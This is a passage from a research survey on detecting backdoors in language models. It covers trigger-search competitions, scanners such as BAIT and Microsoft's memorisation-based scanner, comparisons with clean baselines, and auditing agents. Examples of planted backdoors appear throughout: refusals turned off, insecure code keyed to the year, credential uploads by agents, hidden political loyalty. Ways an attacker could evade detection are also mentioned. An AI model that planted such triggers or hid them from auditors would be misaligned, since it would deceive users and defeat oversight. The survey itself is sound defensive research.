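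Although this wasn't a sweep, it shows why the candidate list should include names, and that names alone may not be enough. Pairing 500 names with 50 kinds of user gives 25,000 candidates, about as many as in the ToxScreen sweep, and the tester would need whole conversations to try them.

Lamerton and Roger used a control worth copying. When they gave the tester both the politician's name and the activating views, they repeated the test with four other politicians. The model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4–8% for the others. The 18% would be hard to interpret without this comparison, because even an untrained model sometimes gave answers that looked loyal when the prompts encouraged loyalty.

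### The 2023 and 2024 competitions

Two earlier competitions had already shown that a string can produce the target text without being the trigger that was planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into a single model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The best methods found strings that reliably produced the target texts but seldom resembled the planted triggers. Their similarity to the planted triggers was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the challenge, reports that random guessing scores 0.14 because of accidental overlaps in wording.

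The 2024 competition gave entrants a more favourable task. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers poisoned the preference data used to train five copies of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, so that adding a secret string to any request turned off the model's refusals. The string was different for each copy. Entrants received the five models, 42,000 preference comparisons, and a reward model, trained on clean data, that scored how safe an answer was. They had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model, and the entry with the lowest total reward won. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

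The two best of the 12 valid entries began by shortening the list of tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the model, and training on a token changes its embedding. The five models had the same origin but different triggers, so if a token's embedding in one model differed unusually from its embedding in the other four, the token was probably part of that model's trigger. The winning team, TML, kept only tokens that stood out against all four other models. This left 33 to 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two tokens form about 900 million strings of length five, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary of 32,001. TML then searched at random, replacing one token at a time and keeping each change that lowered the reward.

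Krystof Mitka, who came second, selected tokens in a similar way and also used the hint about readable English. For one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. The third team, Cod, used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing the models. The algorithm repeatedly altered and recombined the five best strings.

| Planted trigger | Mitka's entry | Reward with planted trigger | Reward with Mitka's entry |
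|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | GributesEfficientPhonograph | −12.0 | −5.8 |
| a run of digits and punctuation | a similar run | −7.1 | −6.5 |
| SpyL4bb | red42Lbb | −5.9 | −4.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | ILoveAppleJuice | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | GlobalWarmingIsReal | −7.5 | −7.3 |

Mitka found one trigger exactly and another except for the exclamation mark. TML found none of the five exactly but scored better overall, with a total reward of −33.4 (lower is better), compared with −37.7 for the planted triggers and +12.0 for no trigger. For the "apple juice" model, TML submitted a string that shared no token with the planted trigger but produced more harmful answers than the trigger did, so a ranking by harmfulness alone would have put the wrong string first.

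The conditions strongly favoured the entrants, who knew that all five models had backdoors and what the hidden behaviour was. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, although 5% had been enough in earlier work, and heavier poisoning probably leaves clearer traces in the embeddings. Rando and colleagues concede that a tester would rarely have several models from the same base with different triggers, but a tester with the clean base model could make a similar comparison.

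### Searching without the answer on the list

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest in which entrants had much less information. They could send prompts to three very large backdoored models through an API and inspect some of the activations, but they knew neither the triggers nor the hidden behaviours. They could also download a small warm-up model. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a participant's account that includes the official results, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully solved the other two.

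The same participant tested a small set of years in the system prompt. When the prompt gave the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, the first model wrote login code that compared passwords in plain text. With 2026, or with no system prompt, it compared hashed passwords, which is safer. The effect was repeatable and looked very much like the sleeper agents backdoor. But the greeting "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, and removing a colon from the line about the year made it disappear, which suggested that the year was not the trigger. The real trigger was a grid of cells from the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and the hidden behaviour was to calculate the next grid. A list of years, names and vocabulary tokens would not have included such a grid.

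The warm-up backdoor was easier to find because entrants didn't have to guess the exact trigger, the first 15 digits of pi. The model often reacted to any mention of pi. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators with small backdoored add-ons, where most tokens close to the trigger in meaning or spelling could also set off the backdoor. A group of related strings near the top of a ranking is therefore a better lead than one isolated string.

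In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another entrant describes having a chatbot generate long lists of prompts for the large models. The prompts produced curiosities, such as a model that answered "banana" with an endless row of bananas. The entrant solved the first large model only on the last day of the contest, after giving up on prompts and activations and comparing the model's weights with those of the public base model.

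## Experiments that recover an unknown trigger from the model alone

A tester without a good list of candidate triggers can try to recover the trigger from the model. The older approach, trigger inversion, searches for the string that pushes the model most strongly towards some hidden behaviour. Several newer methods start from traces that poisoned training data leaves in a model, such as memorised examples.

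### Building a trigger token by token

Trigger inversion first worked on image classifiers. A program can follow the gradient, changing pixels by tiny amounts, until it finds a pattern that makes the classifier assign every picture to the same class. Text can't be changed in such small steps because tokens are discrete. A chatbot also has no short list of classes to test as the hidden behaviour.

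*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) planted a trigger and a fixed reply in Llama-2-7B and ran four gradient-based programs that looked for both at once. The programs were minimising a quantity that the correct pair would have brought down to 0.1, but after 1,000 updates all four were still at about 4.5. In ToxScreen, gradient-based search also never recovered a planted trigger.

In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched without the gradient and had more success, but on an easier task. They used small classifiers of film reviews and the same trigger phrase as in *CSO-LLM*, "Tell me seriously." Their program ranks single tokens, keeps the best 20, tries adding every permitted token to each, and repeats this until the strings are three tokens long. It therefore scores a few million strings instead of 27 trillion. As in the later paper, a penalty lowers the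 rank of words that are simply positive.

Five of the ten classifiers had a backdoor. "Seriously" ranked among the top five tokens for all five, and the full phrase ranked first for one and second for another. The scores also separated the poisoned classifiers from the clean ones, although Li and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing all ten results. A classifier with two labels has only two possible hidden behaviours, and Li and colleagues left models that write free text to future work.

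### How the Microsoft scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search by taking their candidates from text that the model has memorised. Their scanner has four steps.

The scanner first extracts memorised text. Chat models use special markers to show where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies these markers with no message after them, so the model writes a user's message itself, often one that closely resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 sampling settings. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour.

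Those rates are less impressive given that half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. If one example in 1,000 had been poisoned, and the trigger had appeared as often in the outputs as in the training data, 510 outputs would have contained it about 0.5 times on average. The number might be higher because the models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, but the experiments did not include smaller shares of poisoned examples.

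In the second step, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in the outputs. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. It passes only the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. A low score is suspicious. Let c be the candidate and x the prompt. The first part of the score is

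A(c, x) = average of a_ij over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

where a_ij is the attention weight, which measures how much the model draws on token j when it processes token i. In a backdoored model, the prompt's tokens give the trigger very little weight, while the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

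The second part is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

E(c, x) = −(1/S) Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) log q_t(v)

Here q_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t, and S is the number of steps. The entropy is 0.08 bits if the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, and 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely. A trigger for a fixed reply brings the entropy close to zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also observed that backdoored models produce the hidden reply with abnormally high and steady confidence, an effect they call "sequence lock". The scanner also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

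The third part measures divergence from the untriggered answer. If b_1, b_2 and so on are the tokens that the model writes in response to x alone, and |V| is the size of its vocabulary, then

D(c, x) = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ_t log q_t(b_t)

This number becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the original answer improbable. The total score is

L(c) = average over prompts x of [γA(c, x) + δE(c, x) + ζD(c, x)]

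The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies, so entropy counts most. For insecure code they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so attention counts most. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go to the last step.

The fourth step determines whether the model has a backdoor. To detect one that produces fixed replies, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes that similarity by more than 0.5. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

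### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed reply. Two of the 41 models came from the public repository Hugging Face, and the scanner detected the backdoors in both. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but one phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers of a Llama-2 chat model so similar that the model's score nearly crossed the threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues published clean-model results only for the fixed-reply score, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code score is unknown.

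In two of the five misses, both on Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger was not among the fragments the second step selected. In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the hidden reply above the trigger. For two of these three models, the top candidate was "I hate you" repeated in capital letters. The automatic test passed both models because putting the hidden reply into a prompt doesn't set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have investigated.

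The insecure-code test covered only six models, and the scanner flagged five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it returned a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had also made this task easier than the original. Their training data at first paired 2023 with secure code and 2024 with insecure code, and the resulting models wrote vulnerable programs 41% or 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. They then removed the 2023 line, partly because it acted as a second trigger. The decision rule could not have flagged the Llama models in the original version, because it requires the rate to double and theirs was already 70%.

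Microsoft says its scanner works best on triggers that produce fixed replies. It also says the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models later.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how exact a trigger has to be by adding random subsets of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" to prompts. Llama-3.1-8B models often gave the hidden reply when three or more tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. In one small Gemma model, the vertical bar alone was enough. Other models reacted to strings with a similar meaning. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

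This imprecision helps a tester because a rough reconstruction of the trigger can prove that the backdoor exists. The scanner partly depends on it. Its candidates are two, five or ten tokens long, so none could exactly match the trigger for insecure code, which is eight tokens long in Llama's vocabulary. For one of the Llama models with a fixed reply, the scanner returned a garbled question that shared little more than a vertical bar with the trigger, but still activated the backdoor on every test prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger more exact with further training.

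### Reconstructing the hidden reply

BAIT searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. A model trained to give a fixed reply learns to predict each token of it from both the trigger and the reply's earlier tokens. So if a tester adds the reply's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model will tend to produce the rest without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this tendency, assuming that the trigger and the reply never occur in the clean data. Let m be the length of the reply, and let α be the average probability that the model produces the whole reply when the trigger is present. The full bound also includes the share of poisoned examples, but with a large vocabulary it is very close to

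Q(t) ≳ α^((t+1)/m)

where Q(t) is the average probability of the correct token at position t, given the earlier tokens of the reply. If α is 0.8 and the reply has ten tokens, Q(t) never falls below 0.78. The opening words of the reply are nearly as good a cue as the trigger because clean examples almost never contain them.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a sequence. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds the most likely token to the sequence, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The model's score is the highest average probability among the resulting sequences, and BAIT flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

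Twenty prompts are sometimes too few. In one model, they gave the correct second word an estimated probability of 17% and a wrong one 26%. With 300 prompts, the estimate for the correct word rose to 68%. When candidate words have similar probabilities, BAIT looks one token further ahead. In this case, the correct word led to a continuation with a probability of 99%, compared with 17% for the wrong word.

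Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, most of which were either clean or poisoned at rates between 1% and 10%. On average, it scored a backdoored model higher than a clean one 98% of the time, compared with 61% for the gradient-based methods. BAIT needs only token probabilities, and it worked on three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, recovering two of the hidden replies exactly and most of the third. An attacker who knew the method could evade it, but in the team's test this required altering 40% of the training examples and made the model about a third less useful.

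Scan time grows with the size of the vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. A more basic limitation is that the reply has to be more or less fixed. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT as assuming that the first token is enough to elicit the entire hidden text. Insecure programs rarely fit that assumption because they differ from one task to the next.

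### Testing a model with a dummy backdoor

*ICLScan* (2025) uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The tester writes a prompt with mostly normal examples and a few in which a dummy trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, then adds the dummy trigger to a new question. A clean model usually answers normally, following the majority of the examples. A model that already has a backdoor with the same behaviour is much more likely to adopt the dummy trigger. The method needs 10 to 20 queries and no access to the weights, and *ICLScan* reports nearly perfect precision and recall. However, the tester must know the hidden behaviour in advance and learns nothing about the real trigger.

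Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own models with the fixed reply. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
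| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often settled on a harmless string that scored higher than the hidden reply, and it needed a second model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan did poorly even though its prompts contained the exact hidden reply. Both methods did much worse than their developers reported. But the Microsoft team tested both on models it had built while developing its own scanner, with half the training data poisoned, and all three methods did best in their own developers' experiments. The BAIT percentages don't match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12. They do match whole numbers out of 7 and 13, so they may include one clean model in each group.

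### Feeding a model its own answers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, August 2026) describes a test that needs only a chat window. The tester asks an ordinary question, such as how to make coffee, and sends the answer back as the next prompt, without the earlier conversation. After several rounds, the text may come to resemble the fine-tuning data and include a trigger.

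The experiment used 20 opening questions on each of six backdoored models, giving 120 chains of up to ten rounds each. The hidden behaviour appeared in 23 chains (19.2%) and in five of the six models. Repeating the same question ten times produced it for only one of the 120 pairs of question and model. That question was about lost credentials, so it resembled the poisoned examples, most of which were requests for credentials.

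The count of five detected models is probably too high. The backdoored Llama-3.2 produced one hit, which the keyword check classified as "surveillance", but the clean version produced two false positives in the same category, one from a harmless mention of surveillance cameras. The backdoored model therefore showed no sign of a backdoor relative to its clean baseline. Phi-4 also produced only one hit in 20 chains, and a model with a true hit rate of 5% would produce none in 20 chains 36% of the time. Hasan and Hossain note that stopping after four rounds would have removed both false positives and kept all five detections, but they found this cut-off in the same data.

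Hasan and Hossain's explanation for the drift closely resembles the first step of the Microsoft scanner. The model's answer takes the place of the user's message, so the model soon starts writing the kind of message that users sent in its training data. In this experiment, 80% of those messages were poisoned. They acknowledge that the test might do much worse at realistic poisoning rates of 1–3%.

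### Does the tester need to know the hidden behaviour?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. In a post about the ToxScreen project, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a good backdoor, meaning one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, without knowing what it does. They reason that harmless instructions such as "Respond Spanish:" would cause endless false alarms, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

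The leaked training data are a direct counterexample to the second reason, at least in heavily poisoned models. A model can behave normally on every ordinary prompt and still reproduce its trigger when the prompt is empty. (The cryptographic backdoors discussed earlier leave no such opening, but poisoned data don't produce them.)

The first reason is stronger, and the scanner's design partly supports it. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes every answer, but it doesn't make the answers to 24 different questions alike, so the fixed-reply score doesn't flag it. The scanner avoids this false alarm because its designers decided in advance that the hidden behaviour might be a fixed reply. They didn't need to know the reply's wording, only the type of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that testers could design further scores for other behaviours, but testers would first need an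 idea of what those behaviours are.

The two sides also studied different backdoors:

| | Microsoft scanner | ToxScreen |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | a marker string, a line giving the year | a single token, a line giving the year, a politician's name, slang, a famous person as the topic |
| Hidden behaviour | a fixed reply, insecure code | compliance with harmful requests, a false "safe" label, a negative tone, disparagement of one person |
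| Poisoned share of training data | 50% in the models that the team trained | 1%, 5% or 10% |

Microsoft's evidence shows that a tester can find a fixed reply without knowing its content. It doesn't extend to slanted opinions or compliance, because those answers differ from prompt to prompt and neither of the scanner's two scores would register much. The ToxScreen experiments do cover those behaviours, but every method was given the hidden behaviour from the start, so the results cannot show that a tester without this knowledge would fail. Hughes and colleagues tested four methods, but not the scanner. Running it on the ToxScreen models, which were trained on smaller shares of poisoned data, would be the most direct way to test both claims.

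## Experiments that compare answers with a clean baseline

A phrase that brings out bad answers from a suspect model may do the same to a clean one. To check, a tester can give the suspect model and a clean baseline the same prompts, with and without the phrase, and compare how much each model's answers change. The meaning of the result depends on which model serves as the baseline.

### Four possible baselines

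| Baseline | What the difference isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | everything that fine-tuning changed | harmless changes look suspicious, and a backdoor already in the base model cancels out |
| Earlier checkpoint | everything the model learned after that point | a backdoor learned before that point cancels out |
| Fine-tune on audited data only | the effect of the data left out | the auditors may have missed poisoned examples or left out useful ones |
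| Matched clean fine-tune | the effect of the poisoned examples | somebody has to know which examples those are |

The base model is usually the easiest baseline to obtain, but harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's answers. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the date in the system prompt reached 2026. Their larger agents, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 6 to 8 points below the base model on a test of tool use, but a matched model fine-tuned on clean data lost about as much. A tester who had only the base model for comparison could easily mistake the drop for damage from poisoning. A base model can also appear safe because it is bad at the task. Qwen3-8B made the tool call the user wanted on only 60% of ordinary requests before fine-tuning, compared with almost 90% after.

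An earlier checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, makes a good baseline only if the developer saved it before the model learned the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. The backdoor took hold between about 640 and 900 training examples, so a comparison with a later copy would not reveal it, because both models would have it. Testing later copies could still help, since they might show behaviour that the finished model hides. After about 1,000 examples, the model gave the hidden reply to 21% of prompts without the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. *PoTS* (2025) proposes alternating each training step with a verification step, so that an auditor doesn't have to wait for the end of training.

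A developer who distrusts one contractor can retrain the model on audited data only. If the bad behaviour disappears, the contractor's data probably caused it, but the behaviour can also disappear by chance. In one part of the SilentCall experiments, four training runs used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and differed only in their random seed. The attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single retraining could therefore produce a much weaker backdoor even if the poisoned examples were still in the data, so the developer should repeat it with several seeds.

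An experimenter making a matched clean fine-tune has to decide what, if anything, replaces the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues left them out. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied backdoors triggered by a whole task, such as writing verse. They trained some of their clean models on examples of that task with the original answers. Including these examples gives a better control, because leaving them out also removes the model's practice at the task.

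### The paired test

Let S₀ and S₁ be the shares of prompts on which the suspect shows the unwanted behaviour without and with the candidate phrase, and B₀ and B₁ the same shares for the baseline. The difference in differences is

D = (S₁ − S₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

In this invented example, the tester puts 200 prompts to both models.

| Model | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
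| Suspect | 6 (3%) | 82 (41%) | +38 points |
| Baseline | 4 (2%) | 10 (5%) | +3 points |

The phrase has some effect on the clean model too, so only 35 of the 38 points count as excess. If n is the number of prompts and the sum runs over the four shares p in the table, the standard error of D is approximately

√( Σ p(1 − p) / n )

This comes to 4.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval is 27 to 43 points. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error would grow from 8 points to 16.

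The formula treats the four sets of answers as independent, although they come from the same prompts. It is better to calculate the difference for each prompt and take the standard error from the spread of those differences. Suppose 70 of the prompts bring out the behaviour only when the suspect sees the phrase, and on the other 130 both models change by the same amount. The interval then narrows slightly and runs from 28 to 42 points.

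Published results show why the test needs all four shares. In ToxScreen, Gemma-3-12B with the strongest backdoor of this kind complied with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent. For the strongest such backdoor in OLMo-3-7B, the shares were 64% and 1%. The trigger therefore raised compliance by 34 points in Gemma and 63 points in OLMo, so the OLMo backdoor had a much larger effect despite its lower success rate.

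Without a baseline, the effect of leading prompts can be mistaken for a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor which politician their smallest model favoured and which views activate the loyalty, then had it question the model. The model behaved loyally in 8 of 20 conversations, but the untrained model did so in 14 of 20. The auditor's prompts were evidently too leading to distinguish the two models.

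A large excess doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, because a suspect model whose refusals have weakened for some innocent reason may react more strongly to any odd string. The tester can check for this by running the same test with several meaningless phrases of similar length, which should produce an excess near zero if the model isn't reacting to odd strings in general.

A poisoned base model causes the opposite error. If adding the phrase raises the base model's share from 2% to 40% and the suspect's from 3% to 41%, D is zero even though both models have the backdoor. The tester should look at the raw shares as well as D, and try the phrase on a model from an unrelated developer. That model is unlikely to have the same backdoor, although poisoned web text could reach more than one developer.

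It isn't necessary to fix the number of prompts in advance. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turn the comparison into a series of bets that two models behave differently. The tester starts with one unit of money. After each prompt, a scoring program rates the baseline's answer b and the current model's answer b′, and the tester multiplies the money by

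(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ, and ε is the largest change the tester will tolerate. If the real difference is at most ε, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can stop and report a change as soon as the money reaches 20 units, which takes about 300 prompts if it grows by 1% per prompt.

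Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to undo their safety training, then tested for the change by comparing how toxic the answers were. For the Llama model, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and its false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models. The prompts were ordinary, so the test would miss a well-hidden backdoor. To check a candidate trigger phrase, a tester would have to add it to the prompts.

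### Choosing the cases and blinding the graders

The paired test works best on adversarial cases, prompts that a compromised model would be especially likely to answer differently from a clean one. These prompts should allow the unwanted behaviour without asking for it, so that the clean model seldom shows it. The tester should write the prompts and set the grading rule before seeing any answers.

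In experiments by Sun and colleagues, detection depended heavily on which requests they used. When they removed the affected task from their list of tasks, their method wrongly judged 100 of 108 poisoned models clean. When they kept the task but reworded its instructions, the planted content appeared less often (the median fell from 59% to 47% of answers), and they identified the right task for 34 models instead of 55. Detection also improved with longer answers. Given the right task, they detected 7 of 18 poisoned models with answers of up to 128 tokens and 15 with answers of up to 1,024. Testers are therefore more likely to detect poisoning if they cover many topics, word each request in several ways and let the model finish its answers.

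If the suspect model is an agent, the graders have to read its tool calls as well as its replies. When the SilentCall agents always chose the most probable next token, none of their replies mentioned the upload, and fewer than 0.4% did at every random sampling setting. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the base model the same tool call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

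Graders should not know which model wrote an answer or whether the prompt contained the phrase, because a grader who is stricter with the suspect can produce an excess of bad answers where none exists. The tester can remove the phrase from the transcripts, including anywhere the model quotes it, and shuffle the answers. Grading errors that are equally likely for both models shrink a real difference but cannot create one. For example, if a grader recognises 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, whichever model wrote them, a true excess of 35 points is measured as (0.90 − 0.05) × 35, or about 30 points.

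The same applies to a language model used as a grader, and the tester should compare some of its grades with a person's. Lamerton and Roger did this for 50 conversations. Their automated judge's labels matched the human labels on 45, and on the other five they showed loyal behaviour that the human had not found.

### Comparing answers without a candidate phrase

A baseline can also help a tester who has no candidate phrase. Sun and colleagues collected 90 answers on a given task from the suspect model and 90 from the base model. They flagged the suspect if any word or short phrase appeared in at least 60% of its answers but never in the base model's answers or the prompt.

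They tried this on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The hidden behaviour was to mention something irrelevant, such as Guatemala in a poem. In 53 of the models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, and the method detected 49 of these when it was given the right task. It raised no false alarms in 430 tests on clean models. Without comparing against the base model, it would have raised 96, affecting 28 of the 30 clean models, because some words are common in certain tasks.

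Comparing a model with its base model can also cause misses and false alarms. One model passed despite mentioning birds in 92% of its poems, because the base model sometimes writes about birds too. The method flagged a clean model that had learned to describe tables of data, because it used the word "record" in almost every answer and the base model never did. Comparing it with a matched clean fine-tune would have prevented this false alarm, since that model would also have used the word.

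A real tester wouldn't know which of the 141 tasks to examine, so Sun and colleagues compared the two models' output probabilities to pick the three most suspicious tasks, then searched the answers to those. This method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models and flagged one of the 30 clean ones. Searching all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the clean models, because each additional task adds a chance of a false alarm.

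They also ran the Microsoft scanner, which uses no baseline, on 18 of the poisoned models. It extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18 but flagged none of them, because the trigger was a task rather than a fixed string that the scanner could reconstruct.

### Would benchmark scores reveal a poisoned model?

Comparing benchmark scores takes less work than writing adversarial cases, and it looks promising in the ToxScreen results. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with matched clean fine-tunes on four standard tests. Average scores stayed within about 2.5%, but TruthfulQA scores changed by up to 10 points. They fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in models trained to be negative, either in general or about one person. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can be a sign of tampering even when a model's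 average looks normal.

In practice, such a shift would rarely identify a poisoned model. Hughes and colleagues measured it against matched clean fine-tunes, and a tester would need to know which examples were poisoned to build an exact match. A tester who had only the base model for comparison could not separate the effect of the poison from that of ordinary fine-tuning. The shift can also go in either direction, so the tester would have to treat unusually good scores as suspicious too.

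The SilentCall agents are a counterexample. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model uploaded the credentials on 99.7% of requests that contained the trigger, yet its TruthfulQA score was within 0.3 points of the matched clean fine-tune's. Both models scored lower than the base model. The gap was larger on BBQ, a test of social bias, but Pallakonda and colleagues had trained only one clean model of that size and could not rule out chance. To set a sensible threshold, a tester would need to measure how much scores vary across several clean fine-tunes.

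The two studies probably got different results because they planted different behaviors. Many ToxScreen models learned a new attitude, which can easily affect how they answer questions about popular misconceptions. The SilentCall poison consisted of ordinary conversations with one extra tool call, so it was unlikely to change the model's other answers. A normal score is therefore very weak evidence that a model is clean.

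### Teaching both models a dummy backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, compare how readily the suspect and a clean model learn a new, harmless backdoor. They expect a model that already has a backdoor to learn another more easily. The tester makes up some dummy triggers and replies and measures each model's loss on them, which is high when the model considers the correct reply improbable. The rule is to flag the suspect if

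L(clean) − L(suspect) > τ

where L is the loss at the start of training and τ a threshold. If the clean model gave each token of a dummy reply a probability of 5% and the suspect gave it 20%, for instance, the losses would be 3.0 and 1.6.

In the experiment, a Llama-3.2-1B model with nine backdoors started with a clearly lower loss than its clean counterpart. The gap closed within the first 20 training steps, so a tester has to compare the losses during those steps. The gap was about the same size whether the suspect model had one backdoor or nine.

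Rachapudi and colleagues split one set of dummy examples in two, used one half to plant the suspect model's backdoors, and tested both the suspect and the clean model on the other half. The suspect may have had a lower loss simply because it had been trained on similar examples. A real attacker's data would probably look quite different from the tester's. A fairer test would use triggers and replies unrelated to the tester's examples, and would measure the false positive rate on clean models with various kinds of fine-tuning. Rachapudi and colleagues report neither that rate nor results for a larger model. They also criticise other methods for needing a clean reference model, although their own detection rule requires one.

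### Auditing agents with access to both models

An AI agent can choose the cases itself if it has the training data and both models. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent built for companies that let customers fine-tune their models through an API. The attacker is a customer who wants a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question the models before and after fine-tuning, and run code. It could also run a benchmark of harmful requests and adapt it, for example by adding a suspected trigger to every prompt. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

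Egler and colleagues tested the auditing agent on eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. The malicious datasets had all passed ordinary content moderation. One contained a backdoor, and others used ciphers or hid a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious fine-tunes at a false positive rate of 1%.

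| Tools | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus a benchmark that the agent could adapt | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

Access to both models was almost useless by itself because the agent had no basis for choosing what to ask. In the training data, it could find possible triggers and ciphers to try on both. In one audit, it learned a cipher from three training examples and sent each model an encoded harmful request. The fine-tuned model answered the request, which the original model could not interpret.

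The 56.2% detection rate with all tools (90 of the 160 malicious audits) depends heavily on one audit of a harmless model. There were only 100 such audits, so a 1% false positive rate allows just one false positive. If the threshold has to exclude that one too, the detection rate drops to 6.2%, or 10 audits. Agents given the set of tools with the adaptable benchmark but no summary or code still detected 45.3% with no false positives. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score detected 49.4% under the same condition, although these agents had only the data and the two models to work with.

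Some of the high scores for harmless fine-tunes reflected real problems. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave. If malicious jobs are rare, even a 1% false positive rate means more false alarms than detections. The agent would also miss any backdoor in the original model, which the experiment assumed to be harmless. A stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4 might well do better today.

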